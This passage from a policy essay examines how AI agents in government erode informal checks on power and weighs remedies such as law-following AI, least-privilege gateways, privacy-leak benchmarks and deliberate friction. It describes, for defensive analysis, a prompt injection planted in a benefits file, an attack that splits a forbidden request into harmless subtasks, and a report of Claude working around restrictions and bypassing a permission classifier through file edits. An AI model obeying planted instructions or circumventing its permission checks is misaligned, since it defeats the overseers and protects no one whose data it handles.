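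Rozenshtein sets out a version of this objection based on a point the Supreme Court has stressed in its opinions, that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. If that gives the president a right to control the executive branch, an AI model that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions could look like the fullest form of democratic accountability. Rozenshtein rejects the argument and uses it to show where the Court's reasoning could lead. One reply is that voters also elect Congress, which writes the laws that officials carry out. Another is that few people choose a president based on what an AI model would guess the president wants on matters such as wetland permits.

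American law protects employees who refuse to break the law, but it gives no similar protection to those who stall a lawful policy because they disagree with it. A government could keep the first kind of resistance and try to reduce the second. This would be difficult because officials often have to act before a court has decided whether an order is lawful, and people are quick to conclude that a policy they hate must be illegal.

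If officials stall every new tool, the government may become too weak to protect anyone. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that advanced AI could produce a despotic state, but also that a state could lose its authority to private groups that use AI more effectively.

Human discretion can also be corrupt or biased. Livermore himself notes that in criminal cases, the random assignment of a judge or prosecutor can determine whether a defendant gets years in prison or supervised release. Software could treat similar cases alike, but in an interview published as ECPS's *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, the political scientist Jason Anastasopoulos warns of "automated majoritarianism", in which AI handles average cases efficiently while minorities and people with unusual circumstances do worse. Those people benefit from a good caseworker but may suffer under a prejudiced one. An agency can test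 software, but not a caseworker, for this kind of error on thousands of past cases.

### Whether agents help overseers as much

Even if AI makes officials less likely to speak up, it might also help outsiders find abuses without their help. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that citizens could use agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and what those politicians have said before, which now takes time and expertise. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) argues that although AI has become a tool of repression, it also helps activists organize and makes it harder for autocrats to hide corruption.

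O'Keefe and colleagues propose several ways to help the government's official overseers. Government AI could automatically send updates to congressional committees, report certain abuses or comply with subpoenas. A separate AI system could audit the government's AI without revealing secrets, and whistleblowers could contact investigators through an untraceable channel. These ideas still need research, and an executive that disliked them would have good reason to resist them.

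AI agents are unlikely to help governments and their overseers equally. Suppose agents cut the cost of reading a million pages from $1 million to $1,000 for both a ministry and the legislature that oversees it. The ministry can start reading its own files immediately. The legislature first has to learn that the files exist and then persuade or force the ministry to release them, and cheaper reading does little to speed that up. The Robodebt inquiry succeeded partly because it had the legal power to demand documents.

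O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a president can direct AI toward a single goal, while members of Congress have to agree with one another and often put party first. The executive also has more tasks to automate. They therefore expect AI to shift power from Congress and the courts to the executive unless policy prevents it.

Overseers gain most from agents where records are already public. A local reporter could use an agent to compare ten years of city contracts with campaign donations, which the newspaper could not have afforded before. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that AI's political effects depend heavily on existing institutions and the strength of civil society. Anything the reporter found would matter much more in a city with independent prosecutors and real elections.

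With secret programs, outsiders usually need an insider to tell them where to look. A reporter's AI agent can help read leaked files, but someone still has to leak them. AI could also make it riskier for insiders to speak up. The agents that Lermen and colleagues tested could identify many anonymous writers from details in their posts, and an agency could use similar methods to find the author of an anonymous complaint.

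### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another response is to build the refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey their users only within the law. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order and would not use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. The paper calls agents that are loyal without this limit "AI henchmen".

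To argue for building in refusal instead of relying on lawsuits afterward, they use the example of a prison. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent running the prison does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because the law does not treat it as a person. The staff who withheld the medicine were deceived, and in some states the government is immune, so the prisoner may have no one to sue.

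They prefer this approach to banning government agents altogether. Agents could improve public services, and regulators might need them to supervise private companies' AI. To enforce the requirement, Congress could bar agents from sensitive jobs until tests show that they follow the law, and courts could cancel decisions made by agents that break the law.

Someone still has to decide what is unlawful. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it across a whole agency. A more appealing approach, according to the article, is to have agents predict how a court would rule, ignoring improper ways of winning such as bribing a judge or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court, so agents would have few rulings on which to base those predictions.

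The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, a president could get around a refusal by obtaining a favorable legal opinion. But if agents could reject them, software could overrule an elected president on a disputed legal question. Courts could settle such disputes, though one judge's mistake might at once change how every government AI agent behaves. The article suggests giving these cases to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

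*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records further problems that scholars raised. Designers would have to choose whether an agent follows the literal text of a law or its purpose. An agent that rigidly obeyed every minor rule could cause some of the same harm as perfect enforcement. It might also learn to treat some groups as more likely to break the law, and refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. However, few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain government AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

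A law-following agent would have trouble judging the governor's aide's request for the nurses' addresses. Punishing people for signing a petition would violate the First Amendment, but the request doesn't mention punishment, and officials sometimes have good reasons to match names with addresses. A clerk might become suspicious and ask what the list is for. The agent would have to do the same, and it would need some way to check the answer. If it refused, the aide could still look for a person willing to do the work. Richardson's refusal to fire Cox became national news, but nobody else would know about the aide's request unless the agent also reported it.

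A law-following agent also gives no protection against an unjust law. Livermore wants officials to be able to resist even lawful orders, but under this proposal only the remaining human staff could do so. In 1943 an agent at the US Census Bureau could have handed over the names of Japanese Americans in Washington, because Congress had legalized such transfers the year before.

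## Limiting what an agent may access

A law-following agent that can open the motor vehicle records has to judge why the aide wants the nurses' addresses. Removing its access makes that judgment unnecessary, because the agent then has no addresses to give. Computer security has had a principle for setting such limits since 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges needed to do the job. They also argued that a system should check every access, instead of checking a program once and then trusting it.

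Need-to-know rules limit what people can access for the same reason, but excess access does more harm when an agent has it. One example is the forgotten layoff list that the office assistant found.

### How the principle applies to an agent

An agent first needs its own identity. If it logs in with a caseworker's password, its actions are recorded as the caseworker's, and nobody can revoke its access without also locking out the caseworker. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in every system, though they caution that such surveys are only indicative.

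An agent's permissions should cover one task, not everything its user may do, and they should separate reading from acting. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that labels each tool by its effect, such as reading, communicating, spending money or deleting, so permission to read a bank statement does not include permission to move money. The system's rules can also control payment details, for example by requiring the agent to take the recipient from a particular record.

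Permissions should expire quickly too, but a time limit alone works badly for something as fast as an agent. Suppose an agency withdraws a permission, but the login already issued works for another 15 minutes. In that time, a clerk who opens one file a minute could open 15 more, while an agent that opens 20 a second could open 18,000. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin that limits the number of actions instead of the time. If a login works only 50 times before the system checks it again, the agent can take at most 50 more actions, however fast it is.

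Software outside the model has to enforce access limits, because an agent may misread or ignore written instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude at times worked around restrictions. Having an AI classifier approve each action is not enough either. Tallam cites an evaluation on deliberately ambiguous cases in which the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and puts a separate monitor between the agent and its tools.

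Finally, the system needs a log that the agent cannot alter. Surapani and colleagues want it to record the task, the person behind it, each request, the rule that allowed or blocked the request, and the information that influenced the agent. Such a log can reveal a lot about the people whose records the agent read, so it needs its own access limits.

### One request to a benefits-fraud agent

Suppose Omar Haddad, a caseworker, suspects that Lena Ortiz had unreported wages while receiving benefits from January to June. Haddad asks the agency's fraud agent to check. A permission service issues a permit that names Haddad, the case and the task. The permit lets the agent read Ortiz's claim and her wage records for those six months, and save a draft report in the case folder. It expires when Haddad closes the case or after 40 actions, whichever comes first.

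The agent cannot reach any database directly. It sends each request to a gateway, a program that compares the request with the permit.

| What the agent requests | Gateway's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz's benefit claim | Allows | The permit names this claim |
| Ortiz's wages for the past five years | Returns January to June only | The permit covers six months |
| Her brother's claim | Refuses | The permit covers one person |
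| A stop on Ortiz's payments | Refuses | The agent may read the claim but not change it |
| A draft report in the case folder | Allows | The permit includes this one kind of writing |
| Ortiz's July wages, after Haddad closes the case | Refuses | The permit has expired |

The request for the brother's claim came from an anonymous letter in Ortiz's file, with instructions to check the brother too and email the result to an outside address. In this kind of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent mistakes them for orders. The gateway could refuse the request without recognizing the trick. Surapani and colleagues make the same point with a calendar assistant that reads a meeting invitation asking for salary data. The assistant's task is to summarize meetings, so its permit covers neither salaries nor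 outgoing email.

If the brother really was hiding wages, the agent missed it by refusing to look, and Haddad needs a second permit to check. But if a supervisor has to approve that permit, Haddad must explain why the agency should examine someone accused only in an anonymous letter. The clerks in the aide's case used to ask for explanations like this.

Where a check runs affects what it can stop. Software next to the agent can detect that the letter prompted the request, but it misses requests sent by another route. A check inside the wage database intercepts every request, but it may detect only a valid login from the fraud unit. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks because no single location provides both full context and full control.

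### Why agents are harder to limit than ordinary programs

A payroll program does the same things every month, so an administrator can list the files it needs once. An agent investigating fraud plans its work as it goes, and each answer may raise a new question, so nobody knows in advance which files it will need. There are also many tools it could use. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 in public collections for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. Developers are therefore tempted to grant broad access at the start.

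Alternatively, a model can write the permit from the user's request. In ToolFence, this model sees only the request and a reviewed list of tools, so a planted letter cannot influence the permit. But the permit only keeps the agent within the request, so if the aide asks for the home addresses of nurses who signed a petition, the model could permit exactly that. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses the request only to narrow the access the agent already has. This would stop the aide only if someone had set that broader access to exclude the addresses.

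An agent may serve several people with different access rights. Suppose a department's shared assistant can read personnel files on behalf of the director and case files on behalf of everyone else. If a caseworker asks why a colleague is away, the assistant might use the director's access to answer from the personnel file. Security researchers call a program that misuses one party's authority on behalf of another a confused deputy. To prevent this, the system has to attach the caseworker's identity to every request the assistant makes for them, and check the caseworker's rights as well as the assistant's.

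The problem grows when agents pass part of a task and some of their permissions to other agents. The fraud agent might use a second agent to add up Ortiz's wages. That agent needs six monthly figures, but not Ortiz's name or the rest of the claim. An agent can narrow access this way with a type of credential called a macaroon, because the holder can add restrictions before passing it on and the recipient cannot remove them. Surapani and colleagues found no such narrowing in the Model Context Protocol's rules or in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a commercial service. On Amazon's service, a second agent uses the permissions granted to its role instead of a reduced share of what the user delegated.

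Software faults can widen access without anyone intending it. Tallam describes a commercial AI platform with separate user workspaces. When the link between a session and its workspace failed, the software gave the session access beyond the workspace without warning. Another component reported that it had set up the restricted session when it had not. Engineers fixed both faults by making the system stop when it could not confirm the limit. Both cases come from a single platform, so they do not show how common such faults are.

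### When every fact is permitted but the conclusion is not

The largest gap in least privilege is that it controls access to separate records, while harm often comes from combining them. Tallam puts the problem formally. A person may see the items d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, and an agent combines them with a synthesis function f. Is the result

r = f(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

also permitted? Ordinary access control checks each d and never asks about r.

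Suppose an office assistant handles expenses, calendars and travel for a manager, who is allowed to see all three. It has these records for an employee called Nadia:

- d₁, pharmacy: in November the company's wellness allowance paid for folic acid, a vitamin.
- d₂, calendar: Nadia blocks out 90 minutes every fourth Wednesday.
- d₃, travel: Nadia canceled a January trip to a region with Zika, a virus that is dangerous in pregnancy, but kept a trip to Oslo.

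A manager asks an AI assistant who should lead a project over the summer. The assistant recommends someone other than Nadia because records that include a vitamin receipt and a canceled flight suggest she is probably pregnant and may be on leave by then. The manager was allowed to see every record, but Nadia had not told anyone at work, and the company has no right to work out that she is pregnant and use it against her. A busy manager would probably never have connected the receipt with the flight.

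The conclusion might also be wrong, but Nadia could lose the assignment either way. She may take folic acid for anemia, see a physiotherapist on Wednesdays, and have canceled the trip because the client moved the meeting.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give a condition for this kind of leak. If S measures how sensitive a piece of information is, a leak occurs when

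S(r) − max S(dᵢ) > δ

so the conclusion must be more sensitive than the most sensitive single fact by more than a threshold δ. On an invented ten-point scale, the receipt might score 2, the calendar and the trip 1 each, and the pregnancy 9. With a threshold of 3, this is a leak, because 9 − 2 = 7. The formula clarifies the problem, but an agency could not yet program it into a gateway, because the paper supplies no way to measure S.

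Database designers have faced a simpler version of this problem for decades. Suppose a company reveals only salary totals. If ten people on a team earn $600,000 together, and the nine who joined before May earn $545,000, the newest member must earn $55,000. Designers can refuse to answer overlapping questions or add small random errors to the totals. Surapani and colleagues explain that these defenses do not carry over directly to agents, which combine text from many tools.

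An organization also cannot list every dangerous combination in advance. An assistant with 20 sources has 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Tallam adds that the function that combines the sources is a neural network whose behavior nobody has formally specified, and that the person asking may not know which sources contributed to the answer. The official who asked about Ruth Dale's Tuesday morning saw one line, with no sign that it came from three agencies' files.

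### The Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk benchmark

An agent with a harmless goal can collect facts from several tools and infer something sensitive that none of the tools contained. Qiao and colleagues call this danger Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk, and they tested how often models reveal such conclusions. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draw on privacy laws and industry standards to write descriptions of sensitive facts, and they used 70 of these descriptions, in seven categories. Gemini then turned these into 420 invented cases. The researchers removed poor results by hand at each stage.

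Half the cases contained scattered clues to a private fact, and a model passed these if it answered without revealing the fact. The other half added a harmless explanation, such as a note that a medicine was for the user's father, and a model passed these if it did not treat the situation as sensitive.

The test covered eight models whose weights anyone can download. The models received every tool's output at once, with an instruction to be pragmatic and helpful. On average, they revealed the private fact in 90% of the cases with clues and wrongly treated 33% of the harmless cases as sensitive. In 59% of the matched pairs, a model handled the harmless version correctly but revealed the private fact in the version with clues, so misunderstanding does not explain most of the leaks.

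The researchers then added instructions to use as little data as possible, draw no sensitive conclusions from harmless facts, and remove private information from the answer. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Leaks without instructions | Leaks with instructions | False alarms without instructions | False alarms with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 95% | 24% | 30% | 10% |
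| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81% | 33% | 38% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 92% | 39% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 91% | 81% | 41% | 38% |
| Average of all eight | 90% | 47% | 33% | 21% |

The instructions helped a great deal, but the average model still leaked in almost half the cases. Qiao and colleagues also suggest that better reasoning makes leaks worse, because the large Qwen3 model leaked more in its "thinking" version. The evidence for this is weak, since the thinking version of the smaller Qwen3 model leaked slightly less than the other version (89.5% against 91%).

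The study's exact figures warrant caution. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged all the answers, including its own. The reported leak rate of 23.53% for the best model cannot come from all 210 cases, since 49 leaks would be 23.33% and 50 would be 23.81%. The study did not measure whether models given the privacy instructions still did the user's job well. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none are from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

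Giving the models all the data at once also hid one way an agent can prevent leaks, which is not to collect the facts in the first place. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes a benchmark for data collection that checks whether an agent opens irrelevant files, ignores a confidentiality warning, or fetches records from outside the period it was asked about.

People can also exploit the gap on purpose. Tallam cites an attack that splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking subtasks. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. A manager who knows that the assistant will not discuss pregnancies could ask it about receipts, appointments and canceled trips one at a time.

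### Remedies and their cost in usefulness

The simplest remedy is to keep the records apart, so that the assistant that plans staffing never sees pharmacy receipts. This works when someone has foreseen the dangerous combination, but people may not think to separate calendars from travel bookings, which they often need together. The manager also loses the use of a single assistant for all office work.

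Another approach tracks where information came from. Each fact carries a label that follows it into every summary and answer, and a monitor blocks answers whose labels break a rule. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* can trace information across several agents. A company could then keep any answer based on health receipts from reaching a manager. Tallam reports that PCAS, a system of this kind, raised models' compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%.

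The PCAS result is encouraging for rules that someone has already written. *Agenra* (2026) describes another monitor and acknowledges that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. Labels show which sources contributed to an answer, but not what the answer reveals. So if the assistant had read Nadia's receipts before checking the calendar, a strict rule might block even the answer that Nadia is free on Tuesday.

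Query budgets limit how much an agent can learn. In *Trident* (2026), one model plans the work and another reads the data. When the planner sends a query, it sees only a short part of the answer. The system counts that part against a budget and keeps the rest sealed. Agenra's monitor counts every permitted attempt against a quota, even if the tool then fails, so an agent can't get extra tries by repeating failed requests.

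An information budget works better against bulk searches than against a single revealing conclusion. It could stop the fraud agent from reading 10,000 claims. But 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one person among a million, and revealing whether Nadia is pregnant takes only one. A budget small enough to hide that answer would leave the assistant unable to do much. In the sources they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent uses according to what its task requires.

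Purpose labels state what each record is for. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the person's consent to the data and check both at each access. A label saying "expense claims only" would keep Nadia's receipt out of a staffing decision. But a calendar exists to help people plan work, so its label would probably allow staffing decisions. The certificates in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* record the purpose of a request, but they do not prove that every later use of the data fits that purpose.

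*Purpose IR* (2026) limits what an agent may keep in memory to what the user's purpose covers, even when the agent needs to read more detailed records to finish a task. The paper reports a large reduction in unauthorized retention, with the agents still able to do their tasks. This could stop the assistant from remembering Nadia's pregnancy and mentioning it to someone else next month, but it would not necessarily keep the pregnancy out of the first answer.

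The remaining proposal is to review conclusions before anyone sees them. Qiao and colleagues recommend an independent privacy check that the model cannot bypass, but they tested only written instructions. To notice that an answer reveals a pregnancy, an AI reviewer would need much the same ability to make inferences as the agent. The false alarms in their benchmark suggest that it might also hold back many harmless answers. A human reviewer might judge better, but would be slower and would also learn Nadia's secret.

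Surapani and colleagues rated ten kinds of security mechanism against seven requirements. Limiting what combined access reveals was the only requirement that no mechanism met more than partially. The ratings are the judgments of two of the reviewers. The review's search ended in mid-2026, but the later systems described here do not clearly meet that requirement either.

It is also hard to compare how much these remedies interfere with legitimate work, because studies often leave out the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses. Without that figure, a system that refuses everything looks perfectly secure. PrivacyPeek avoids this problem by comparing agents only on the tasks they complete. Tallam cites one protocol for delegating permissions that let 79.5% of actions proceed, sent 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. We would need to know how many of the blocked actions were legitimate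 to judge whether that is a good result.

### Owners who can rewrite the permissions

Least privilege restrains the agent and the person using it, but not an owner who can change the permissions. Haddad cannot make the fraud agent open the brother's claim, but the head of the agency can have the permit rules rewritten to cover relatives, or remove the gateway. According to Surapani and colleagues, the organization that deploys an agent chooses its tools, sets its policies and supplies its credentials.

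*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a partial answer in which the party responsible for a data source sets the maximum access, and each agent's policy can only narrow it. If the motor vehicle department sets the maximum for its own records, the governor's aide cannot exceed it by configuring an agent more permissively. Access software cannot, however, restrain the people who run it.

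President Trump's March 2025 order on information silos shows the difficulty. If each agency had protected its records with a gateway, staff could have carried out the order by raising the gateway's limit, and the gateway would then have enforced the new limit as reliably as the old one. The Privacy Act would still have applied, but the gateway would have blocked an unlawful search only if someone had written the act's restrictions into its rules.

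The protection is stronger when the owner of the data doesn't answer to the person who wants it. In many US states, voters elect the governor and the secretary of state separately, and the secretary of state usually runs elections. The aide would then need the secretary of state's consent to let an agent read the petition. If the governor appoints the heads of all three offices, the aide may be able to get permission just by calling each one.

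## Delays and checks added on purpose

If the governor's appointees run all three offices, access limits may not keep the nurses' addresses from the aide. The state could still make the search slower, more expensive or harder to hide, as its incompatible files once did by accident. When lawmakers lose an accidental protection like this, Surden advises them not to simply rebuild it, because the old barrier also blocked useful work and nobody can predict which uses of a new technology will prove valuable. Surden therefore proposes a principle of least constraint, under which lawmakers restrict only the conduct they know to be harmful.

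In practice, lawmakers would ask what barrier the technology lowers, what unwanted conduct that barrier was limiting, and what else could limit it without restricting other uses. In the nurses' case, the state could require outside approval for any search that starts from a petition and still let the nursing board use agents to renew licenses. Surden also urges lawmakers to act before a technology spreads, so that a replacement is ready when the old barrier falls.

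| | Accidental friction | Deliberate friction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Blocks good and bad uses alike | Can apply to chosen uses only |
| Visibility | People often notice it only once it has gone | People can read the rule, so they can defend it, attack it or look for gaps |
| Cost | Slows all work, and rarely appears in a budget | Slows less work, but someone has to pay approvers and auditors |
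| Repeal | Disappears when technology changes, without a vote | Ends when someone with authority changes a law, a policy or a setting |

Least constraint depends on lawmakers knowing which conduct is harmful, whereas an old paper archive also stopped abuses nobody had thought of yet. Where a mistake would be irreversible, such as handing over the addresses of people in hiding, it may be safer to start with a broad restriction and relax it later.

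### Systems that are slow by design

Engineers sometimes slow a system down on purpose. Ohm and Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency*, describe a stock exchange called IEX that sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fiber-optic cable. The cable delays each order by 350 millionths of a second, which is meant to remove the advantage of traders who profit from being slightly faster than others. Similarly, an iPhone locks for 15 minutes after a seventh or eighth wrong passcode and for an hour after a ninth, which keeps a thief from trying thousands of codes with almost no inconvenience to an owner who mistypes once.

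Ohm and Frankle present such delays as a way to follow Surden's advice, because a designer can adjust the delay until it resembles the barrier that technology removed. They propose "a server on Mars" for face recognition. Companies that offer face recognition to the public would have to wait at least four minutes before naming a face. A stalker could then no longer identify a stranger walking past, but someone sorting family photos would hardly notice the delay. To protect a child who plays in a park all afternoon, regulators could set the delay at several hours.

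This kind of delay works less well against an AI agent, which doesn't get impatient. An agent could submit 10,000 faces at once and receive 10,000 names four minutes later. To limit the volume, the rule would have to require that each user's requests be processed one at a time. At four minutes each, a user would get at most 360 names a day.

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues apply a similar idea to policing. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that police who automate one stage should preserve or add inefficiency in another. In an earlier experiment, they found that an automated system could have issued a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets in a one-hour trip, on a route where there were never more than two police cars. Under their principle, a town that installed speed cameras might have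 an officer review each violation before sending a ticket.

The principle doesn't specify how much inefficiency is enough or who should bear it. A slow appeals process is inefficient, but it burdens the driver, much as complicated forms burden people who apply for benefits. The proposal protects people better if the extra work falls on the agency that wants to act against them.

### Matching the check to the abuse

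Different checks stop different abuses. Requiring a written reason before a search discourages officials from looking up neighbors out of curiosity and gives auditors a claim to test. But an AI agent can write a plausible reason for any search in seconds, so the responsible official should have to sign the reason, and auditors should compare it with the case file.

A cap on queries limits bulk searches. Suppose a caseworker normally opens 30 files a day and the agency sets a cap of 60. The caseworker will rarely notice, but looking up 12,000 petition signers would take 200 days. The agency has to apply the cap to each person, not each agent, because someone with 100 agents, each allowed 60 files a day, could finish in two days. A cap does not protect an individual critic, because an official can open that person's file with a single query.

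Waiting periods give courts time to respond to actions that might otherwise be finished first, such as the suspension of 100,000 nurses' licenses. They protect people only if someone who might object learns of the plan during the wait, so they usually need to be combined with notice to the people affected. Notice also exposes mistakes, since the person concerned often knows at once that a record is wrong. The police can't warn a suspect before a raid, so a notice rule needs exceptions, and officials will be tempted to use them too often.

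Two-person approval guards against a lone insider, such as a clerk who sells addresses. It would not stop the governor's aide if both approvers worked for the governor, so the second approver should come from an office that the first approver's boss does not control.

Requiring a warrant for combined searches would guard against aggregation. A judge would decide whether an official may join Ruth Dale's address, medical claims and ride records. Lawmakers would have to define a combined search, perhaps as any search that joins one person's records from three or more agencies. That threshold is arbitrary, but software can check it. Officials might get around it by running several two-agency searches and joining the results themselves, so the rule would also have to cover related searches over a set period.

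When the agency itself is the abuser, its own approvers are little help. Oversight then requires an outside auditor with complete logs, the legal power to demand documents, and permission to publish its findings.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI provides the best natural experiment with several of these checks. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government also collects Americans' messages to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search the collected messages for an American by name, phone number or email address. They must normally have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

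For years the FBI's computers made it very easy to break this rule. One tool searched many databases at once and included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some staff searched that data without realizing it. The tool also let staff run a long list of names as one batch with a single justification. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), FBI staff improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

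The FBI's first major remedy failed. From 2019, staff had to give a reason before they could see the results of a search for an American, but they could pick the reason from a drop-down menu. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

The FBI made larger changes in 2021 and 2022. It excluded Section 702 data from searches by default, so staff had to opt in. It also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and advance approval for sensitive ones, such as those involving politicians or journalists. In September 2023 it removed the data from the tool that searched many databases at once, which reversed some of the integration that had made abuse easy. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

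| Twelve months to November | Older count | Count without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. The lower 2022 figure comes from a one-page government summary, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and the older counts come from an encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

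Comparing 3.4 million with 7,413 would greatly exaggerate what the checks achieved. The older method counted repeated searches for the same term, which is why 2022 has two figures. The 2021 total also included about 1.9 million searches that the FBI ran in very large batches during one unusual operation to find potential victims of foreign hackers. Without those, the older count would still have fallen by about 86% between 2021 and 2022, from 1.5 million to 204,000.

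Batches also distort the figures. If a batch contains 50 search terms and only one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. When staff run fewer batches, the total can therefore fall much faster than the number of Americans they look up.

No group of FBI staff kept using the old rules, and the FBI introduced new training and penalties at about the same time. But three other intelligence agencies that search Section 702 data provide a rough comparison. Their combined count of search terms for Americans rose from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024, while the FBI's fell by 90%. The number of foreign targets also grew, so a decline in foreign threats probably doesn't explain the FBI's drop. However, the other agencies have different missions, and one of them counts terms differently.

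The remaining searches also followed the rules much more often. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans from the year after the 2024 law and found that 98.6% complied. The main legal test was failed by 68 searches, 37 of them because someone had mistyped a search term. But this review covered only searches that staff had labeled as concerning Americans. In 2021 the department had found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches, most of which treated Americans as foreigners.

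The new checks may also have stopped some searches that the FBI should have made. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were very worried about missing threats. Their concern resembles the problem with the wall before September 2001, when officials who feared punishment avoided sharing information even when it was permitted. Nobody has published an estimate of how many useful searches the FBI now fails to make. At least 4,720 of the 7,413 searches it made in 2025 concerned the subject of an investigation or a person the FBI was trying to protect, so most of the searches it still made had an obvious purpose.

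The count rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI called a slight increase. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported the rise, citing an FBI letter to Congress. The total was still 94% below the 2022 figure.

This is good evidence that an agency can greatly reduce its searches for Americans while keeping the power to make them. It's harder to tell which change mattered most. The failure of the drop-down menu suggests that requiring a written reason does little when staff can supply one with a click. Changing the default probably helped a lot with little downside, because it stopped searches that staff had never meant to run.

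### When people approve too much

The 9,089 searches amount to about 25 a day across the whole FBI, few enough for lawyers to read each request. AI agents can produce far more requests, and people who see a constant stream of them tend to stop reading carefully, which researchers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. To measure attention, an organization could occasionally insert a request that nobody should approve and count how many people reject it.

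Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and interrupting. This approach can be sensible when the user is able to undo a bad edit to a program, but it offers little protection when a single step discloses someone's address.

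People may also defer to a computer's advice even when they are paying attention, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. An official who reads an agent's confident explanation of why a search is lawful may defer to it in the same way.

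Approvers do better with fewer, more important decisions. An agency could let an AI agent read files within one case without asking, and require approval only before the agent adds a person to the case, combines its files with another agency's records, or takes action against someone. The approver should see the original evidence before the agent's recommendation, and have enough time to consider refusing. An agency that expects a lawyer to approve 400 requests an hour allows nine seconds for each, which is too little time to read a case file.

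### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah offers a model for using human reviewers where they are most needed. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterward, then check only a weekly sample for later patients. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

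The early stages can reveal frequent mistakes, but they provide weak evidence about rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That rate might be tolerable for a skin cream, but an agent that freezes bank accounts would need many more supervised cases.

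Checking a sample is also much better at finding common errors than at finding a single deliberate abuse. If an auditor reads a random 5% of an agency's searches, an aide who makes one improper search has a 95% chance of escaping notice. The auditor would do better to read every search that involves journalists, political donors or officials' personal critics, and sample the rest.

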